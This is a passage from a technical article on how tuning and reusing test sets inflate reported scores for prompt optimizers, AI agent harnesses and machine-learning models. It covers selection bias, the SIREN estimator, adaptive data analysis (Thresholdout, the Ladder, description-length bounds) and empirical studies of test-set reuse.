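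MIPROv2, a prompt optimizer, closely resembles the developer's situation because it writes its list of instructions before using validation scores to search it. When Hu and Tang gave it 16 validation tasks on Banking77, the validation scores implied a 5-point improvement, but the returned prompts were 1.6 points worse than the original on held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the overstatement was 2.4 points instead of 6.6, though the difference could be chance, since there were only five runs at each size. On TREC, the larger validation set also led to better prompts, with a held-out gain of 11.4 points against 5.8. Noise in the selection scores therefore inflates the reported score and makes the tuner pick a worse candidate.

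Ursekar and colleagues offer evidence from whole harnesses in HarnessOpt-Bench. They paired each of five frontier models with three coding harnesses and had every pair optimize an agent for four benchmarks, three times per benchmark, making 180 runs. During a run, the optimizer received detailed results on development tasks but only an overall score on validation tasks. Of the 162 runs with a validation score, 115 ended with a test score below their best validation score. We would expect about half to do so if the two sets were equally hard and there were no selection effect.

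The researchers do not attribute the whole difference to selection, because the validation tasks might be easier than the test tasks. They "claim only that the visible best score is optimistic". Their caution is justified because the sets are small. Terminal-Bench, for example, has 36 validation tasks and 36 test tasks. At an accuracy of 40%, the difference between a system's scores on two random sets of that size has a standard error of 11.5 points, even without tuning. All 45 runs on a benchmark also use the same split, so the study effectively has only four random splits rather than 162, and one easy validation set could account for dozens of the 115 cases.

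The budget also limits how much selection could have occurred. Each optimizer could run only enough tasks for four complete evaluations on the validation set. With 66 tasks, picking the highest scorer of four equally good candidates would overstate its score by about 6 points on average if their errors were independent, and by less if they were correlated. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes a fixed list of candidates, whereas these optimizers wrote later candidates after seeing earlier scores.

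Comparing the starting harness's scores on the validation and test sets would help separate the two explanations. If it also does worse on the test set, by about the same amount as the tuned harness, the sets differ in difficulty. Hu and Tang adjust for this by subtracting the starting prompt's gap from the final prompt's gap to find how much of the reported gain is false.

### Scoring the winner or scoring the procedure

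How to correct the winner's score depends on what the corrected number should estimate. Suppose a developer runs a tuner once and gets a configuration with a true accuracy of 67%. If other people ran the same tuner on fresh tuning tasks, their configurations would have an average true accuracy of 63%. The developer about to deploy this configuration wants to know the 67%, while someone deciding whether to use the tuner on a new project, or comparing it with another tuner, wants to know the 63%.

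A single evaluation on a test set that played no part in tuning can estimate the first number. The second number describes the whole procedure, so estimating it directly requires running the procedure more than once. *Nested cross-validation* is the older method for this. Cawley and Talbot's 2010 paper on selection bias in performance evaluation, which Hu and Tang cite, discusses the underlying problem for conventional machine learning.

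Nested cross-validation divides the tasks into, say, five groups. The developer sets one group aside, runs the entire tuning procedure on the other four, and scores the resulting configuration on the group set aside. The developer repeats this for each group, so every task is used for testing once and no configuration is scored on tasks that were used to choose it. The average of the five scores estimates how well the procedure does when it tunes on four fifths of the data. It is not the score of any single configuration, because the five runs may return different ones. The method also requires at least five complete tuning runs, which is a serious obstacle when one run involves thousands of model calls.

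Zhang and colleagues designed SIREN, short for Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN, to avoid repeating the tuning. It works as follows:

1. When tuning ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates. SIREN adds no new ones.
2. The system runs every candidate on a pool of tasks that the tuner did not use.
3. SIREN splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
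4. It turns the candidates' accuracies on the scoring half into weights, with larger weights for higher accuracies.
5. It applies those weights to the candidates' accuracies on the held-out half, which gives a single weighted average.
6. It repeats the split ten times and averages the results.
7. It calculates how much each task contributed to the final estimate, then multiplies the contributions by random numbers thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval.

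The last step is a form of *bootstrap*, a family of methods that estimate uncertainty by reshuffling or reweighting the data already collected. The calculation includes both of a task's possible effects on the SIREN estimate. A task in the held-out half changes a candidate's measured accuracy, while a task in the scoring half changes the weights. In simulations with shortlists of 2 to 10 candidates, intervals meant to contain the target 95% of the time did so in 93.9% to 95.9% of trials.

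The conventional interval around a winning score is much less reliable when the winner is chosen from many candidates. In another simulation with equally good candidates, the interval contained the true accuracy 95.7% of the time with one candidate but only 49.3% with 50. Whenever the interval missed with 50 candidates, it was above the true accuracy.

SIREN weights the candidates instead of choosing the top one because, when two are nearly tied, adding or removing a single task can change the winner. The usual calculations miss that source of variation. In simulations with two close candidates, intervals based on choosing the top candidate contained their target as little as 89.8% of the time. With weights, the rate stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

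### What SIREN's benchmark results measure

Zhang and colleagues then tried SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They tested eleven open-weight models with two tuning methods and four budgets on each subject, for 176 combinations in total. The tuners could use 100 questions, and the separate evaluation pools held 1,251 mathematics questions and 1,101 law questions. The shortlists had ten candidates for random search and six for DSPy, a prompt-tuning toolkit.

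For mathematics, the winner's score exceeded the reference value by an average of 3.1 points with random search and 1.4 with DSPy. For law, the averages were 1.9 and 1.0. SIREN's average error was between −0.2 and +0.1 points in all four groups. SIREN also correctly indicated whether the tuned system beat the untuned one in 167 of the 176 cases, compared with 109 for the winner's score.

But the reference value in this comparison is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule, and that rule hardly favours the better candidates. It is a softmax, which gives candidate k the weight

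e^(s_k/τ) / (e^(s_1/τ) + … + e^(s_K/τ)),

where s_k is the candidate's accuracy, between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature that controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. The experiments set τ to 1. Suppose one of ten candidates has an accuracy of 40% and the other nine have 30%. The best candidate receives a weight of 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%. The weighted accuracy is 31.1%, almost the same as the plain average of 31.0%. A developer who deployed the best candidate would get 40%.

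The winner's "bias" against this reference includes the real difference between the best candidate and the average one. For example, when Qwen2.5-7B was tested on mathematics with random search and the smallest budget, the winner scored 32.4% and the reference was 21.3%. With 1,251 questions and ten candidates, luck could explain at most about 2 of those 11 points. The paper also includes a method that picks the top candidate on half the questions and scores it on the other half, repeated over several splits. This method gave an estimate of 32.3%, so the winner was about as good as its original score indicated, and the shortlist also contained much weaker prompts.

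The choice of reference also changes the measured effect of tuning. The untuned system scored 32.5% in the same case. By the weighted standard, tuning lowered the score by 11 points, but a developer who deployed the winner would have seen almost no change.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their main comparison mixes estimation errors with differences between the rules, so they add an analysis that judges each method against its own target. They redraw questions at random from the observed results 10,000 times, use each method to choose a configuration, and score that choice by its accuracy on the full set. The average error of the winner's score falls to +0.22 points, compared with −0.05 for SIREN. The average size of the error is nearly the same, at 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both methods now give the right verdict on tuning in 165 of 176 cases.

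Most of the headline bias therefore came from the change of target. But the second analysis probably understates the optimism, because it treats the accuracies observed on the evaluation pool as the true ones and so counts any luck in them as quality. The winner's reported score is also the highest accuracy in the pool, so no redraw can choose a candidate with a higher value, and the error can never be negative.

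Choosing on one half of the questions and scoring on the other gives a better estimate of the true bias. The resulting scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score, on average, in each of the four groups. That difference probably overstates the bias a little, because choosing on half the questions will sometimes pick a worse candidate. The actual bias was probably between 0.2 and 0.8 points. In theory, we would expect a small bias because the evaluation pools were large and the shortlists short. If ten equally good candidates had accuracies near 25% and independent errors on 1,251 questions, the bias would be 1.9 points, and both correlated errors and differences in quality would reduce it.

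SIREN estimates its own target accurately, and the simulation with equal candidates is cleaner evidence of its value. SIREN's average error there was at most 0.3 points, while the winner's reached 4.0. The change of target cannot explain any of this difference, because the weighted average and the winner have the same target when all candidates have the same true accuracy. A lower temperature would bring the weighting closer to what developers do. At τ = 0.01, a candidate with a 10-point lead would receive about 22,000 times the weight of its rival. But the rule would then behave much like picking only the top scorer, so near-ties would be a problem again.

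The paper compares SIREN with nested cross-validation only on law questions, using the model Qwen3-8B and random search. With 20 complete tuning runs, nested cross-validation estimated the procedure's accuracy at 32.4%, and SIREN's average estimate was 32.7%. In a second experiment with ten tuning runs, SIREN's estimate from one run was 35.0%, and the configurations the tuner returned averaged 35.2% on separate questions. The agreement is encouraging, but the second experiment had only five independent sets of tuning tasks. The confidence interval for the gap between SIREN's weighting rule and the full procedure ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, too wide to establish that the two agree to within a point.

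SIREN also needs a pool of tasks that the tuner never used, which a developer with a leaked score lacks. Its guarantees assume a fixed shortlist, so they do not cover a search that keeps generating new candidates in response to the scores.

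## What changes when feedback steers the next proposal

The formulas for the winner's curse assume that the list of candidates was fixed before anyone saw a score. A tuning loop breaks that assumption from its second round, because earlier results guide the design of new candidates. Testing these candidates on the same tasks that produced those results is called *adaptive reuse*. It can produce a much larger optimism gap than choosing from a fixed list, and the number of candidates tested no longer limits how large the gap can be.

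### Why the usual bound fails

The standard guarantee for a test score is Hoeffding's inequality. It applies to a system fixed before anyone draws the test tasks. If the n tasks are independent and each receives a score between 0 and 1, then

P( |score − true accuracy| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n).

With 1,000 tasks, for example, the chance that the score is more than 5 points from the truth is at most 1.3%. For K systems, all fixed in advance, the chance that at least one score is that far off is at most K times as large. This second step is the *union bound*. Solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K scores lie within

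√( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

of the true accuracies.

Hoeffding's inequality applies when the system is fixed before the test set is drawn. For any given system, a few possible test sets are misleading, meaning that the system's score on them is far from its true accuracy, and the inequality limits the chance of drawing one. But different systems have different misleading test sets. If the test set is drawn first, a proposer can search for a system whose score on that set is misleading, and one almost always exists.

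In the extreme case, someone copies the answers to a test of 1,000 yes/no tasks into a lookup table and guesses on any task not in the table. This method scores 100% on the test and averages 50% on other tasks. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for the table on a newly drawn test, which would almost never match the copied answers, but it does not apply to the test they were copied from.

Feedback can have a similar effect when the proposer sees only scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) write each new system as a function of the earlier systems and their scores. Even if the proposer follows a fixed rule, its next system depends on chance, because the earlier scores depend on which tasks happened to be in the test. The union bound would have to cover every system the proposer could have tried under any possible scores. A margin that counts only the systems it did try can be far too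 small.

### A vote among random guesses

Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that needs no skill at the task. In the version here, the test has 1,000 yes/no tasks, and the attacker has 400 lists of random answers to those tasks and to many fresh tasks that the test does not score. The attacker submits each list and learns its score. If a list scores below half, the attacker flips every answer in it, including those for the fresh tasks. The final system answers each task by majority vote among the 400 lists.

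Each list has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score has a standard error of √(0.25/1000), or 1.58 points. Flipping turns every negative chance error into a positive one of the same size. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so after flipping, the lists score on average

50% + 0.80 × 1.58 points ≈ 51.26%.

That is a tiny advantage, but voting adds up tiny advantages. On any one test task, each of the 400 votes is right with probability 0.5126. The expected number of right votes is therefore about 205, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is wrong only if the number of right votes falls below 200, about half a standard deviation below its mean. The probability that the majority is right is

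Φ(0.505) ≈ 69%,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For k lists and n tasks, the general formula is Φ(0.80 × √(k/n)).

On fresh tasks the vote is right 50% of the time, because the scores contained no information about those answers. The optimism gap is 19 points. Blum and Hardt's original version discards the lists that score below half instead of flipping them, which leaves about 200 voters and lowers the test-set score to about 64%.

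An attacker who just kept the best of the 400 lists would score about 55%. With 1,600 lists, the best one would still score about 55%, while the vote would reach 84%. With k lists, the bias from choosing the best one grows with the square root of ln k, while the bias from voting grows, at first, with the square root of k. The union bound also fails here. For the 401 systems the attacker tested, counting the final vote, it gives a margin of 7 points at 95% confidence, but the true gap is almost three times as large.

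Rounding the scores would hardly help, since the attacker only needs to know whether each list scored above or below half. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works even when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 3.2 points in this example. Kaggle, which runs machine learning competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which introduces a much smaller error.

The same thing can happen to an analyst who doesn't intend to cheat. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst using a common strategy, which is to select useful variables and combine them into a classifier. The data had 10,000 variables, none related to the label. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each, then let the 500 strongest vote. The classifier's accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although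 no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. The analyst had used the same holdout set to check each variable and then to check the classifier built from them.

A developer could make the same mistake by testing 400 small additions to a prompt, one at a time, and merging all those that raised the score. Even if each test were sound on its own, the merged prompt's score on the same tasks would include the chance gains from the whole series.

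Both examples have only one adaptive step, so one spare set of tasks is enough to reveal the problem. If the attacker scores the 400 lists on one half of the tasks and the vote on the other half, the vote gets about 50%. Blum and Hardt cite an algorithm that extends this idea to r rounds of adaptive testing, with an error that grows as √(r × ln k / n) for k systems and n tasks. For the same error, ten rounds would require about ten times as many tasks as one round.

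### The worst-case cost of adaptive testing

Theorists have worked out how much data is needed to keep answers accurate under every possible adaptive strategy. They study *statistical queries*, which are questions about how often some yes/no property holds in the source of the data, such as "How often does this system answer correctly?" A method must use n sampled tasks to answer k queries, each to within α of the truth.

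When all the queries are fixed in advance, reporting the sample averages requires a number of tasks that grows as ln k / α², as Lyu and Talwar (2024) summarize in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*. Under adaptive testing, reporting plain averages requires many more tasks. The gap in the voting attack depends on k/n, so the number of tasks must grow in proportion to k to keep the gap constant. Adding a calibrated amount of random noise to each answer reduces the requirement to about √k / α².

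In the worst case, no computationally efficient method can do much better than adding noise. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no such method can give valid answers to more than about n³ adaptive queries on n tasks. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n², which added noise can achieve. The number of tasks must therefore grow as the square root of the number of queries. If the number of queries rises from 100 to 10,000, the number of tasks required at most doubles when the queries are fixed in advance, but rises tenfold in the worst adaptive case.

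The proofs construct an analyst who works out which examples are in the method's sample. They borrow fingerprinting codes, which film distributors could use to trace pirated copies by giving each customer a differently marked version. The analyst's queries act as the marks, and any accurate answers reveal which examples were used to produce them. In Hardt and Ullman's proof, the analyst uses about n² queries to identify one example and repeats this until almost all n are known, which takes about n³ queries in total. The analyst can then ask a question on which the sample is unrepresentative. Steinke and Ullman use an interactive code that lets the analyst identify the examples with about n² queries in total.

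These results depend on several assumptions:

- The method must run in a reasonable time, and one-way functions must exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them.
- The data must be complex enough that the number of possible examples far exceeds the sample size. If each example is described by about n² yes/no features, the limit holds even for methods with unlimited computing time, and without the cryptographic assumption.
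- The analyst knows the source of the data and chooses queries in order to make the method fail.

With unlimited computing time and a fixed number |X| of possible examples, a method can work with about √(ln |X|) × ln k / α³ examples, which again grows only logarithmically with k. Lyu and Talwar proved that this is close to the best possible for methods whose answers must be accurate for both the sample and the source. It is still unknown whether a method could do better if its answers had to be accurate only for the source.

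The square-root law comes from requiring a guarantee that covers every conceivable proposer, including one designed to reconstruct the test set. It does not predict how far an ordinary proposer, which only searches for a better prompt, will overfit.

### Limits based on information

Another approach is to bound how much information the finished system could have absorbed from the test set. The earlier ceiling on the average gap, √(I/(2n)), depends only on the mutual information I between the test set and the finished system, so it also covers adaptive loops. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) points out that this kind of bound can be added up over adaptive steps. In the voting attack, each list returns one bit, so 400 lists return at most 400 bits, or 277 in natural-logarithm units. This gives a ceiling of 37 points, which is valid, unlike the 7-point margin,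 but about twice the true gap of 19.

But this ceiling limits only the average. Imagine a tuner that memorizes the answers to all 1,000 yes/no tasks once in every hundred runs and otherwise ignores them. The mutual information is about 6.9, and the average gap is only half a point. Yet one run in a hundred has a gap of 50 points. Dwork and colleagues make the general point that low mutual information does not make bad outcomes extremely rare. Xu and Raginsky do provide a version that limits the chance of a large gap. For scores between 0 and 1, the gap will exceed α with probability less than β if the number of tasks is at least

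(2/α²) × ( I/β + ln(2/β) ).

Dividing I by β makes this expensive. At 95% confidence, every unit of information counts twenty times.

The *description-length bound* gives a stronger guarantee by counting possible systems. Suppose that tuning could end in any of M systems. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of them has a gap of at most

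√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

This is the same formula as the union bound, but M is the number of systems the process could have produced rather than the number it tested. Because the bound holds for all M systems at once, it doesn't matter how the proposer chose among them. The tasks must be independent draws from the source, their scores must lie between 0 and 1, and the set of possible systems must be fixed before the proposer sees any test results. In the voting attack, each of the 400 lists could end up flipped or not, so once the lists are drawn, M is 2 to the power of 400 and the bound is 37 points.

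### How much each component can store

The description-length bound lets us compare how much information from the test each part of a system could absorb. The next table assumes 500 tasks and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). In each row, feedback affects only the listed choice.

| What the feedback can choose | Possible systems (M) | Bound on the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 6.1 |
| A sampler with 5 settings | 5 | 7.3 |
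| A verifier's pass mark, from 0 to 100 | 101 | 9.1 |
| One of the developer's 240 configurations | 240 | 9.6 |
| A free prompt of 10 tokens | about 10^47 | 33 |
| A free prompt of 100 tokens | about 10^470 | 104 |

The first row is ordinary sampling error, which accounts for most of the bound in the next three rows. Using feedback to choose among five sampler settings adds only 1.2 points, and choosing among all 240 configurations adds 3.5, because the bound depends on M only through its logarithm.

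With a free prompt, by contrast, each token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 50,000 if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. For a 100-token prompt, the bound is over 100 points, which is *vacuous* because no gap can be that large. Lowering it to 5 points would take about 217,000 tasks. When a developer tunes a free prompt together with 4 samplers, 3 verifiers and 4 selectors, the prompt adds 1,082 to the logarithm of M, and the other three parts add 3.9 combined.

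How much test-set information a component can store depends on how much freedom it has, rather than which component it is. A verifier that is a model with a freely written prompt can store as much as the main prompt. A selector with a separate adjustable weight for each of many candidates can also store a lot, and the voting attack is essentially a selector that stores one bit for each of its 400 lists. Harness code can store even more because it can run to thousands of tokens.

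A vacuous bound means only that this calculation cannot rule out overfitting, not that the system has overfitted. The rewritten instructions in Hu and Tang's experiments were also free text, yet with 256 selection tasks, the measured gains of the first accepted changes were almost exactly right on average.

The bound is so loose partly because M counts every possible string of tokens, almost all of which are gibberish that no proposer would write. Bertran and colleagues suggest replacing ln M with ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt. If a model chosen before tuning assigns the tokens in a 100-token prompt a geometric mean probability of one quarter, the bound falls from 104 points to 38, which is still too large to be useful. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to construct a suitable model for prompts written by agents.

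A long prompt also cannot contain more information about the test set than the proposer received. Suppose the proposer never sees the test tasks and learns only whether each of 20 candidates was accepted or rejected. There are 2^20 possible sequences of answers, so a given proposer with fixed random choices can produce at most 2^20 different final prompts, whatever their length. The bound is then 13 points. If the proposer instead receives 20 exact scores, each with 501 possible values, the bound is 36 points. Counting possible feedback gives no useful bound when the feedback includes run records, as in Agentic Harness Engineering.

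### Thresholdout

An evaluator can therefore control the amount of feedback, for example by adding randomness to the selection. Russo and Zou show that if a developer picks at random from the m₀ highest scorers among m candidates, instead of always taking the top one, the upper bound on the bias falls from SE × √(2 ln m) to SE × √(2 ln(m/m₀)). For the 240 configurations tested on 200 tasks, choosing at random from the top 24 lowers the bound from 11.5 points to 7.4, but the developer may pass over the best configuration.

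Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to let a developer check many systems against the same held-out tasks. The developer can use a search set freely but can consult the reused set only through the algorithm. An evaluator first sets a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. Thresholdout then handles each submitted system as follows:

1. If the budget has run out, it stops answering.
2. It computes the system's score on the search set and on the reused set.
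3. It compares the difference between the two scores with T plus some random noise.
4. If the difference is smaller, it returns the search-set score.
5. If the difference is larger, it returns the reused-set score with a little noise added, subtracts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a system scores 72% on the search set and 70% on the reused set, the developer will usually get back 72% and learn only that the two scores are close. If another system scores 85% and 71%, the developer will probably receive a number near 71%, and the budget will fall by one.

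The noise makes the process *differentially private*, which means that replacing any single task in the reused set would barely change the probability of any answer. This holds however the developer uses the answers, including to design the next system. As a result, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen margin τ of the true value. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of systems, so the developer can test a great many systems as long as few of them overfit the search set.

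In the simulation with 10,000 useless variables, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting the holdout set, though the accuracy it reported was off by up to 4 points. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The results are encouraging, but Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires and said that the theoretical settings were not meant for direct use.

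The benchmarks discussed here are far too small for the formal guarantee to apply. To test 100 systems to within 5 points at 95% confidence, with a budget of 10, the paper's formula requires about 55 million tasks. Much of that number comes from generous constants in the proof, so the method needs far fewer tasks in practice, but a developer with 500 tasks still cannot rely on the theorem.

SparseValidate, a simpler algorithm from the same paper, gives only yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Does this system's held-out score differ from its search score by more than 5 points?" It stops after a set number of yes answers, and its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. By Dwork and colleagues' rule, 10,000 held-out tasks would support 1,000 such checks with a 5-point margin, provided no more than three answers were yes. The developer learns from a yes that a system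 has overfitted, but gets no corrected score.

### The Ladder

The square-root law applies to methods that must answer every query accurately. A leaderboard has an easier job, because it needs to report only the best result so far. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) notes that this is also all that hyperparameter tuning requires, and that even deciding when to stop training can take this form. Blum and Hardt's Ladder uses the difference to avoid the worst-case limit. It has one setting, a step size η, and works as follows:

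1. It scores each new system on the hidden test set.
2. If the score beats the best published score by more than η, it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
3. Otherwise it shows the old best score again.

If the step is 1 point and the published best is 70%, a system that scores 70.6% would leave the leaderboard at 70%, while one that scores 71.8% would move it to 72%.

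The developer receives new information only when the published score changes. With a step of 5 points, this can happen only about 20 times, however many systems the developer submits. Blum and Hardt count all the histories the leaderboard could produce and apply the union bound to every system that appears in any of them. With a suitable step, the published best score is, with high probability, within order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the best true accuracy among the k submitted systems. They also prove that no method can achieve an error smaller than order (ln k / n)^(1/2), even for systems fixed in advance.

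As with Thresholdout, the guarantee is weak at ordinary benchmark sizes. For 10,000 tasks, 1,000 submissions and a step of 5 points, the proof guarantees only that the error is at most 16 points, with 95% confidence. In practice the Ladder does much better. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step, publishing a score only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two systems. Under the voting attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, its final score was no further from the truth than the best of the random lists would be by luck alone.

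The attack fails because few random lists beat the best score so far. Among 400 lists in random order, only six or seven will do so on average, even if no minimum improvement is required. The attacker learns nothing useful about the others, so only those few lists enter the vote.

The Ladder also barely changed the rankings when Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result is evidence that the Ladder preserves useful rankings, but it doesn't show that the competition needed the Ladder.

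Its main drawback is that it withholds feedback. A developer whose system improves by less than the step gets no credit for it, and cannot tell a change that fell just short from one that made the system much worse. GEPA could not use such a leaderboard to choose parents, because it needs scores for individual tasks. The protection also weakens if one developer uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of tasks required grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the permitted error. Several tuning runs that share a test set and pool their results would have the same effect. Blum and Hardt's remedy is to run one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

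Publishing only new records does not stop every attack either. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) adapts the voting attack to language-model benchmarks. The attacker submits random routers, which send each prompt to one of two models, and then combines routers by majority vote. Even when the leaderboard revealed only new records in a single overall score, the gap between reused and held-out tasks reached 4.1 points at the 90th percentile, averaged over four benchmarks. The attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. The gaps were larger when the leaderboard reported several criteria.

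Developers may also get some of the Ladder's protection without implementing it. Blum and Hardt point out that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest system scores well above the previous best are effectively running the algorithm. They suggest this is one reason heavy reuse of a test set sometimes causes little overfitting.

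## How much harm reusing a test set does in practice

Machine learning researchers have reused a few popular test sets for years, and two studies in 2019 found little damage from such reuse. The worst-case theorems describe what a determined adversary could do to a test set, but most developers are not adversaries. An earlier and smaller report, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), had suggested that reuse did real damage. It pointed to Kaggle competitions, where entrants submit many models against one test set and the organizers later score the best entries on another, and said that comparing the two sets of scores "frequently reveals significant overfitting".

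### Rebuilt test sets and Kaggle competitions

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers have reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 evaluation images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid labellers nearly the same task. They also built a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a simpler benchmark with ten categories. They then tested models published over a decade on the old and new sets.

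Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and the pattern of losses was the opposite of what overfitting would produce. The newest models had the most tuning behind them, so they should have lost the most, yet they lost the least. On ImageNet, the results fit the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

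A model that scores 70% on the old images would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% would score 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old test set therefore corresponds to a gain of about eleven points on the new one.

A drop between two test sets can come from an optimism gap on the old set, a difference between the sources of the two sets, or sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error explains only about one point. Recht and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the source, because small changes in how they selected images had large effects. They made three versions of the new ImageNet set from one pool of photographs, varying how consistently labellers had to recognize the category in each image. Average accuracy on the three versions was 12 points lower, 3 points lower and 2 points higher than on the old set. The study cannot rule out that reuse had raised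 every model's score by the same amount, because that would change neither the ranking of the models nor the slope of new accuracy against old. Testing for this would require new images from exactly the same source.

Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores entrants see during the competition, and a private part, whose scores they see only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It focused on the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, one of which had 35,000 submissions. Public and private scores nearly matched, differing by only about one point even among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting is most likely.

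The gaps between public and private scores were often larger than a simple model of chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had large average gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues found a defect in each. One did not split its data properly at random, and another took about 4,000 examples from only seven people. The other three each had a public or private test set with few examples (90, 100 and 209). Excluding those three is reasonable in a study of ordinary competitions, but many benchmarks for tuned harnesses are no bigger. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

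### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Neither study controlled the amount of tuning. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) did, in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models, using eight model designs on each of five benchmarks, two for classifying images or signals and three for language. In every run they drew a new split of the data and trained 30 versions of one design with random settings, such as the learning rate. They then picked the version that did best on the validation set and the one that did best on the test set, and compared their test scores. If the two sets are the same size, both ways of choosing pick equally good versions on average, so the difference in test scores estimates the optimism gap.

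The average gap was between 0.1 and 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, which had 60,000 images to divide, and between 1.3 and 2.8 points on RTE, a reading task with only 2,767 examples. For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the gap was smaller than the typical variation from one run to the next. When all eight designs on a benchmark were chosen by test score, the best design did not change on any benchmark, and only two pairs of adjacent designs swapped ranks.

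The rankings were much less stable when only one design had this advantage, and that design overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 cases. A developer who tunes a harness on a benchmark and compares it with an untuned baseline gives the harness the same one-sided advantage, so the stable rankings are little reason to trust that comparison.

Fregonara and colleagues also warn that random search is a weak test of adaptive reuse, because it picks new settings without using earlier results. Their experiment measures the winner's curse, and methods that learn from earlier scores could overfit more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed earlier searches over training settings and found no such overfitting in about 60% of them. The overfitting in the rest was usually mild, according to Bertran and colleagues, but some searches ended with settings that did worse on new data than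 the defaults.

### Why the damage is usually small

One explanation is that developers behave as if they were using the Ladder, the leaderboard that publishes only clear new records. It depends on four premises:

1. Developers use the test set only to ask whether a new system beats the best one so far.
2. They ignore small improvements.
3. They learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed.
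4. A single score determines which system is best.

If all four hold, test results influence later designs only when the record changes, and developers get the Ladder's protection without running it.

The other explanation depends on the finished system rather than on how the team arrived at it. A team may run thousands of experiments and end up with a method that another expert could reproduce from a paragraph. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) estimate how many bits of description a referee would need to reproduce the result if they knew everything about the field on the day the test set was created and had been asleep since. The description-length bound applies to that number of bits, provided the referee knows nothing that anyone learned from the test set.

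This condition determines what the description must include. The referee would understand an instruction to train with a momentum of 0.9, because that technique is older than ImageNet, but "use batch normalization" would need a full explanation. Researchers invented batch normalization later and may have adopted it partly because it raised scores on popular test sets. Arora and Zhang estimate that the image classifier ResNet-152 takes 426 bits to describe to a referee who already knows AlexNet, an earlier network. ResNet-152 had a measured error rate of 4.49% on 50,000 images, counting an answer as wrong if the right category was not among the model's top five guesses. The bound puts its true error rate at no more than 7.39%, with 95% confidence. If the referee does not know AlexNet, the description grows to 729 bits and the bound rises to 8.49%.

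A short description gives a useful bound only if the test set is also large. With 89 tasks instead of 50,000, the description-length bound for 426 bits is over 100 points.

Two other features of image benchmarks may have limited the harm. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, a pair of models was both right or both wrong on 85% of images. Independent errors would have given 62%. They calculated that this similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models for the same margin of error, if all the models are fixed in advance. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that having many possible answers also makes overfitting harder. On a yes/no task, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with 1,000 categories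 it rules out only one.

### Testing the explanations with AI agents

Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour the Ladder explanation over the idea that researchers try only a limited range of models. Such explanations are hard to test on people, who cannot forget what they have learned from a benchmark, but an AI agent can start with no record of earlier experiments. Bertran and colleagues used this to restrict how much validation information could reach a finished model.

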